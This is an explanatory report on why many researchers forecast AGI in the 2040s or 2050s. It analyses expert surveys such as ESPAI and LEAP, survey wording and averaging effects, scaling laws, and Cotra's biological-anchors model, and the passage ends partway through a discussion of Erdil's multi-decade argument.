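# Why some researchers expect AGI only in the 2040s or 2050s: technical uncertainty, caution about scaling, or a missing theory of intelligence

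## What it means to expect AGI in the 2040s or 2050s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, so anyone forecasting when it will arrive must first choose a definition. These forecasts, or timelines, vary widely. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the leaders of AI companies expect AGI within two to five years. Large groups of researchers and other experts give long timelines, meaning that their median year is in the 2040s or later.

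Two of the most quoted forecasts come from expert polls. The first is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at the main machine-learning venues. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 wave until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median years given below for that wave come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The second poll is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

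The other two sources are Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and the AI Futures Project, the small group that published the widely read scenario AI 2027. The group's newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
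| ESPAI, full automation of labor | December 2024 | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
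| Metaculus | February 2026 | An AI system meets four conditions, which include robotic skills | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers | 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development |

The standard abbreviations for the first two rows are HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and FAOL (full automation of labor). LEAP defines "strong professionals" as those at the 90th percentile of their occupation, judged by 2025 performance, and the AI system has to beat them on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do. 80,000 Hours calls the Metaculus test too strict because it requires robotics, where progress lags, and too loose because a system could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs or complete a long project.

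The last row is for what Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone is narrower than AGI, since a system could replace the staff of an AI laboratory and still do badly at other professions. The forecast in this row is also the one that has changed most recently. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the dates for an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

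Then on 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI development at the company Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how reliable the METR estimate is, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but kept his probability for 2027 under 50%. The ESPAI and LEAP respondents all answered before the METR report.

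### The median and the rest of the distribution

Each year in the table's last column is a median, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Forecasters spread probability over many possible years, usually with some left over for "never", and the median doesn't indicate how wide that spread is.

A median forecast of 2050 is compatible with a nearly one in four chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2035. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might give AGI the same chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it has not arrived already. If that yearly chance is just under 3%, the cumulative probability is about 11% by the end of 2030, 23% by the end of 2035 and 50% by the end of 2050.

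Researchers' actual forecasts have a similar shape. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the pooled forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 25% by the early 2030s (as 80,000 Hours reports), and 50% by 2047.

LEAP's headline year of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% probability. If it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s, but still leaves about a 20% chance of AGI before 2040. The calculation is crude, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people, but allowing for the chance that panelists don't agree by 2100 can only make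 the date later.

### How far definitions explain the spread

The forecasts in the table differ partly because they have different targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that made the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

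The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories took up electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not apply to AI. But the distinction between stages matters for reading forecasts, because computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right.

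LEAP's question falls partly in the second stage. The system has to be on sale and affordable, and most of a panel of experts has to agree that it qualifies. Each condition could add years of delay after a laboratory first runs a system with the necessary abilities.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people share a definition and the same information. They note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different views. Their review is limited as evidence because it is not a systematic survey of the literature, and because language models drafted most of the text, which the human researchers then checked and revised. However, the published forecasts support their conclusion about disagreement.

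Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, because a stricter definition often does not come with a later date. HLMI covers both physical and mental tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much as the people they outperform. On abilities alone, LEAP sets the easier target, yet its experts forecast a later year, even though they were surveyed more than a year later, after further progress. The extra conditions about sale and agreement may explain some of this, as may the difference in respondents, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers while ESPAI surveys only people who publish AI research.

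The answers to ESPAI's own two questions are even harder to reconcile. As 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2024 respondents put FAOL 56 years after HLMI. Portfolio reports that the survey team finds it unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Sarma and colleagues note that changing how the question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. A published year therefore reflects at least the milestone being forecast, the way the question was asked, and what the respondents believe about the technology.

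### What scaling laws predict

A good deal of the disagreement about the technology concerns what will happen as developers make AI systems larger. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, begin with a stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers have found that the model's error in this exercise falls in a regular way as the model and the collection grow. Regularities of this kind go by the name of scaling laws, and a common form is:

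L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it was not trained on. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

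The remaining symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B set how much error a finite model and finite data add, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those amounts shrink as the model and data grow.

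Suppose both exponents are 0.3. A tenfold increase in N then halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, and a tenfold increase in D does the same to the third. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to N times D, so halving both terms takes about a hundred times as much compute, and halving them again takes another hundredfold increase. These diminishing returns are predictable, so developers can estimate the loss of a very large model before they pay to train it. Sarma and colleagues therefore count scaling laws, along with trends in computing hardware and investment, among the forecasting inputs that have real predictive value.

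L is still only an error rate on text. The formula has no term for the ability to prove a theorem or manage a project, and a small fall in average error might bring a new skill or nothing that a user would notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models' performance at adding large numbers jumped sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected it to improve gradually with size. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

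The scaling-law formula also doesn't include time. To get a calendar year from it, a forecaster has to predict how fast companies will add computing power and data, and assume how much is enough for AGI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra did this using estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, and got a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses using newer trend data in models of this type give central estimates around 2030, about twenty years earlier.

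The formula also covers only part of what developers now do. Pretraining is one of four drivers of recent progress that Benjamin Todd names in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The others are reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good results), extra computing power while the model works on an answer, and software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.

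### Four explanations of a late date

This report also coins two terms for ideas that have no established names. "Unstructured scaling" means improving AI by increasing computing power, data and model size without deciding beforehand which parts or abilities intelligence needs. A "structural theory of intelligence" is an account of the components or principles that produce general intelligence, precise enough for an engineer to identify what a given system lacks.

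A list of abilities would not count as such a theory. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten domains, drawing on a well-tested model from psychology, and scored AI systems on each. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weakness in long-term memory. Such scores can show where a system is weak, but not what kind of mechanism would remove the weakness or whether more scaling would do so on its own.

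People explain long timelines in four main ways. The first is that several hard technical problems remain, and nobody knows how many years each will take. The second is that we lack a theory of intelligence, so nobody can say whether unstructured scaling leads to general intelligence at all. The third is caution, since earlier predictions of human-level AI failed and trends can change, which gives careful forecasters reason to keep much of the probability in later decades. The fourth is that forecasters have been slow to update dates they based on older evidence.

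A forecaster may fit several of these accounts, and any of them can lead to the same date. Todd offers some support for slow updating. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period, and a person can be wrong about next year's systems and right about how far away AGI is.

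Researchers who believe an ingredient is missing don't always expect AGI to arrive late. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small online poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have said both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or will within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

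## How surveys of AI researchers arrive at a year

The AI Impacts team calculates the ESPAI medians of 2042 and 2098 from many respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three numbers about when machines could do everything that people do, and the team combines these answers into a single curve. The team also decides whom to invite, how to word the question and what kind of average to take, and some of these decisions move the final year by decades.

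*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the fullest account of the method, as used in the 2023 wave. It first appeared as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and a peer-reviewed version followed under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The other waves have a very similar design.

### Invitations and questions

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR). It found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

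The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to take part. To test whether payment would increase responses, the team offered $50 to one pilot group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied substantially more often. The team then offered everyone $50 and sent several reminders.

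For the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Of these people, 2,052 replied, or 10%. Some had received the invitation by mistake, and the team removed them, leaving 1,580 in the analysis.

Survey software randomly assigns each respondent only some of the questions, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, the HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774. Because the assignment is random, each group should resemble the whole sample, so a large difference between two groups' answers most likely comes from the questions they saw.

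Both questions contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents also have to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For the HLMI question only, they must assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

### From three answers to one curve

The team randomly splits respondents in half. One half gets the fixed-probabilities framing and estimates in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gets the fixed-years framing and estimates how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the team kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.) Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

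The team first had to clean up some answers. A few people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. Another 196 people, about 7% of the sample, gave probabilities that fell over time. The chance that something has happened by a certain date cannot fall as the date gets later, so the team deleted those answers. It replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years.

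Three points leave most years blank, so the analysts fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that suits waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how fast it climbs and what shape it has. If F(t) is the curve's probability that HLMI is feasible within t years, and the respondent's three answers are the pairs (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the analysts choose the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

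(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

They then average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline median is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

A gamma curve fits many respondents' answers well. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, the curve can come within about two percentage points of all three answers. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some large errors. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

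Such errors distort individual forecasts but hardly affect the pooled one. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match each person's answers exactly, the pooled forecast changed very little, so the curve fitting doesn't explain the late dates. Data cleaning also seems to matter little, since changes to the code and the cleaning between waves moved the 2022 median for HLMI by only one year, from 2059 to 2060.

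### How the wording moves the date

The wording of the question matters much more. These are the median answers about HLMI from the 2023 wave, before any curve fitting, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Chance named in the question | Median answer | Period named in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

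The two columns on the left show answers from researchers who were asked for years, and the two on the right show answers from those who were asked for probabilities. The median respondent reached a 50% chance after 20 years (2043) in the first group and after 40 years (2063) in the second. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, answered in the same month, and were randomly assigned their wording.

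The groups also gave different probabilities for the same date. For 20 years ahead, the median answers imply a 50% chance in the first group and 30% in the second. For 40 years ahead, the second group gave 50%, while a straight line between the first group's answers for 20 and 50 years gives about 77%.

Grace and colleagues report the same effect after fitting and averaging the curves. The 50% point is 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. These figures are a little lower than the raw medians because the team averages probabilities, which gives more weight to people who expect HLMI soon. In the second group, for example, the average answer was 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40 years, so the average passes 50% after about 35 years, while the median reaches 50% only after 40.

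Grace and colleagues then weight both groups equally and get 24 years, or 2047, a compromise between one group's pooled forecast of 2040 and the other's of 2057. They don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The same effect of wording appeared in 2016 and 2022.

The effect also appears for an ordinary job, retail salesperson, so it probably doesn't arise only because HLMI is hard to imagine. Adamczewski found that among people asked for the year with a 50% chance of full automation, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among people asked for the probability of full automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so about half of them thought the chance was no better than even.

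The framing effect limits what a date in the 2040s can show. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-probabilities wording in 2023, its headline year would have been 2040, and with only the other wording it would have been 2057. Both count as long timelines, but a reader might well draw different conclusions from them, even though the respondents would have known just as much about AI in either case.

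### All tasks or all occupations

The gap between the two milestones, HLMI and FAOL, is even larger. It was 56 years in the 2024 wave, the smallest so far. In 2023 the median years were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, and in 2016 and 2022 the gap was also more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several explanations in their preprint, and the survey data help to judge some of them.

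The extra condition in the HLMI question may explain part of the difference between the two forecasts, but it can't be the main cause. Only that question excluded major disruption to science, so people who answered the FAOL question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, but gave FAOL only 2%. For expected disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to think that a major disruption to science within 20 years was more than 90% likely.

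When the survey asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in the arts, media and sport. Apart from surgeons and other clinicians, few of these people work mainly with their hands. This seems to count against one possible explanation for the later FAOL dates, which is that respondents think of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". That reading would make FAOL later because robotics lags behind other parts of AI.

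Some respondents may have forecast when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Even Sarma and colleagues, who read the survey professionally, get the definition wrong when they describe FAOL as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Busy respondents could easily have made the same mistake.

The order of the questions may also play a part. Before giving a date for FAOL, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of one of the last jobs that would be automated. This is a sensible approach, because FAOL arrives only when the last job can be automated. HLMI likewise arrives only when machines can do the hardest task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to look for that task, so they may have pictured a very capable machine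 and dated that instead. If so, the later FAOL date would be the more considered one, but the published results contain no test of this explanation.

The answers about single tasks give some reason to suspect that respondents overlook hard cases when they forecast HLMI. In the 2023 wave, the pooled forecast was 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics and 24 years for HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task. The difference is small and the forecasts came from different subsets of respondents, so it might mean little, but one would expect HLMI to come well after most of the hard tasks it includes.

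### Mean, median and the choice of headline

AI Impacts publishes HLMI and FAOL as separate results. Adamczewski argues that they are the same question worded in two ways and that analysts should combine them, as they already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. He also takes the median of the individual curves, while AI Impacts takes the mean.

A small example shows why this second choice matters. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities that HLMI will be feasible by a certain year:

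| Year | Five individual forecasts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 30% |
| 2100 | 15%, 85%, 90%, 100%, 100% | 78% | 90% |

The mean gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, although three of the five people think it unlikely by then. Two confident optimists pull the figure up. The median for 2050 is only 30%. By 2100 the mean is below the median, because one determined sceptic pulls the mean down, while the median is unaffected by how extreme that person's estimate is. Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it.

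His results for the 2023 data are as follows:

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski puts the FAOL median at 2110, while Grace and colleagues put it at 2116. The year 2843 shows how much a minority of firm sceptics can affect a mean. If a sizeable group thinks FAOL is many centuries away or will never happen, their curves stay close to zero for the whole period, and the average can't reach 80% until some of those curves rise.

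Combining the questions and switching to the median makes the 50% year 26 years later than the familiar HLMI figure, but the 80% year slightly earlier. Adamczewski's version places more of the probability in the second half of this century and less in both the next two decades and the distant future, so it isn't simply more sceptical about AI.

There are other ways to combine probabilities, and none is obviously right. The ordinary mean barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is still about 5%, even though the first forecaster's probability is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds of n forecasters together and takes the nth root, gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But it breaks down on the ESPAI data, where many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a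 single one determines the result.

Averaging the years themselves works even worse. Among the people who were asked for the year with a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, because the team had recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions improves the forecast, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so he doesn't present 2073 as a correction. Combining the questions is right if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event and neither wording misleads respondents more than the other. The combined date is too late if many FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, and the HLMI date alone is too early if many HLMI respondents forgot about the hardest tasks, but the survey can't show which mistake is larger.

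He is much more confident that analysts should show how far respondents disagree. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%. The FAOL answers are even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents is near zero and another is near 100%, so a pooled probability in between matches very few people's views.

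Respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In the 2023 survey, a subset of respondents were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI; 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". Yet among those asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, the answers ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th.

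Adamczewski finds that other writers have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result, even though AI Impacts gives them equal prominence. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, lead their summary with the HLMI date, 2047, and mention FAOL afterwards. A reader who has seen only one ESPAI date has therefore probably seen the earlier HLMI date. Adamczewski suggests that a short summary should give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, so that readers don't mistake a single year for a prediction.

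### Who answered and who didn't

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its survey, and in 2024, 90% didn't. When a summary of the 2023 results from Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) appeared on a discussion forum, one reader doubted the value of a survey with so few replies. The reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

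AI Impacts replies to this and other criticisms in an October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, arguing that a 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but it would predict only about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a 4% response rate.

AI Impacts also argues that people had little chance to opt in or out based on their opinions, because the invitation was vague. Few respondents dropped out after seeing what the questions were about, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people, so those with a strong prior interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

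These replies are fairly convincing, but most of them concern the survey's findings on risk. AI Impacts shows, for instance, that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe stays at 5% among respondents who have hardly thought about the matter. This doesn't establish that people who ignored the invitation would have given the same dates.

There is less evidence about dates, and it suggests a small bias. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, but researchers with that background were only 84% as likely as average to take part, so a sample without this imbalance would have given a somewhat earlier year. Even if half of all the researchers on the list had studied in Asia, their share of the respondents would fall only from 50% to about 42%, and an 11-year difference across 8% of the sample moves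 the average by less than a year.

According to Portfolio, the survey team believes that staff at the leading AI companies are also under-represented in the 2024 sample, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. If these staff share their leaders' expectation of AGI within a few years, their under-representation probably makes the pooled date later. But adding a small group to a survey of thousands wouldn't change the result much. Suppose the missing staff would have enlarged the sample by a tenth, and all of them had given HLMI a 95% chance by 2042. The pooled probability for 2042 would then be about 54% instead of 50%, which might make the median two or three years earlier.

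The age of the data is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what researchers think now. AI Impacts published the 2024 forecasts 21 months after collecting them, and they predate every AI system released in 2025 or 2026. The median of 2042 is good evidence of what publishing researchers thought at the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence of what they would say today.

A large sample doesn't solve these problems. It lets AI Impacts measure the average opinion precisely, and the margin of error around the 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 only because the sample was larger. Grace and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean researchers had moved closer to agreement. AI Impacts describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

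### What the answers reveal about reasons

The timing questions cover years and probabilities, but not the beliefs behind them. Some of the numbers still make certain explanations of late dates more likely than others.

Most respondents are unsure, at least about HLMI. The median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, so a typical person's 90% date was ten times as far away as their 10% date. Someone convinced that present methods can't produce general intelligence would presumably give almost no chance to the next few years. Some respondents do hold this view, since at least 15% of those asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years answered zero. But the median answer was 10%, so the view was not typical.

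Survey respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. When the team extended each estimate forward at a constant rate, the median area reached human level in 19 years. The direct forecast for HLMI was 24 years, and general intelligence ought to take longer than the median area because the slowest areas have to catch up. The HLMI date is therefore about what a straight-line projection of past progress would give, which leaves little room for an extra delay to discover a theory of intelligence. It also includes no speed-up, although 60% of respondents thought that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it and only 17% thought the opposite.

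Respondents did think scale mattered. In 2023 the team asked them to imagine that one input to AI research had been only half as large over the previous decade, and to estimate how much progress would have been lost. Their answers implied that slower falls in the cost of computing would have lost the most progress, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have lost the least. The differences between inputs were modest, though, and the team suspects that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. The question was also only about the past. A researcher might credit cheap computing with most of the progress so far and still doubt that it will be enough for AGI.

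Since so few respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, many of the dates are probably quick judgements. These judgements can still be informative because they draw on years of experience with the technology, but they may not be based on an argument or a definite theory.

The wording effects further limit what these explanations can account for. Doubts about the technical path, or about whether intelligence needs an undiscovered principle, could make a person's forecasts later in general, but they would not make the 50% date for HLMI twice as far away for people who happened to receive the fixed-years wording. They also can't easily account for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since a missing principle of intelligence would delay machines that do every task just as much as machines that do every job.

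## The case that the technical path is long and uncertain

Many ESPAI respondents probably gave quick judgements, but some forecasters have reached late dates by reasoning explicitly about computing power, money and the abilities that AI systems lack. The most influential of these forecasts was by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She released it in 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux". She has since moved to much earlier dates, so the report is now mainly of historical interest. It shows how plausible estimates led to a median near 2050, and which of them turned out to be badly wrong.

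### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning an AI model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it.

Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in a 2022 summary that there are several ways to count the computation that "trained" the brain. Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

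| Anchor | What it uses as a guide | Central estimate (arithmetic operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A model as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model as powerful as the brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
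| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

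The estimates differ so much because they describe different kinds of learning. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor covers only one person's learning, and she gave it little weight, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

The "horizon" in the table is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. One sentence may be enough for a true-or-false question, but running a company might take years. Longer horizons require more training data and therefore more computation, and the long-horizon estimate is 100,000 times the short-horizon one. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

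For the second question, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends multiply the effective computation available to a developer by about 2.5 each year from 2025, or by ten every two and a half years. At that rate, it would take more than 30 years to cover the 13 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors, and her limits on the trends make the wait for the highest anchors even longer.

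The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 so that it wouldn't look more precise than it was.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which brought her median down to about 2040. She changed her estimates because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought training on short-horizon tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. In March 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt "much too conservative".

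In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examines what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI's data put the factor at 10.7. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which rose by about 200% a year rather than 30%. She had based that estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

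According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast barely changes if one drops the stranger anchors and keeps only an anchor for the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much computation was necessary, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she used single values for important growth rates. Anyone who still defends a late date on these grounds therefore has to explain why growth will slow, or why more computation won't supply the necessary abilities.

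### Erdil's case for several decades

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes both arguments. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, forecasts when AI will fully automate remote work, meaning all jobs that people can do from home. In April 2025 his median was about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. He thinks existing trends point to a date about a decade away but will probably slow down. He doesn't argue that AI needs a new theory of intelligence.

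No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil looks at revenue. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year and treats this as the revenue corresponding to full automation. He bases the trend on the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips. At a constant percentage rate of growth, NVIDIA's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. However, since early 2023 its yearly revenue had grown by about the same dollar amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

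A simplified example shows what that assumption does. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes one year.

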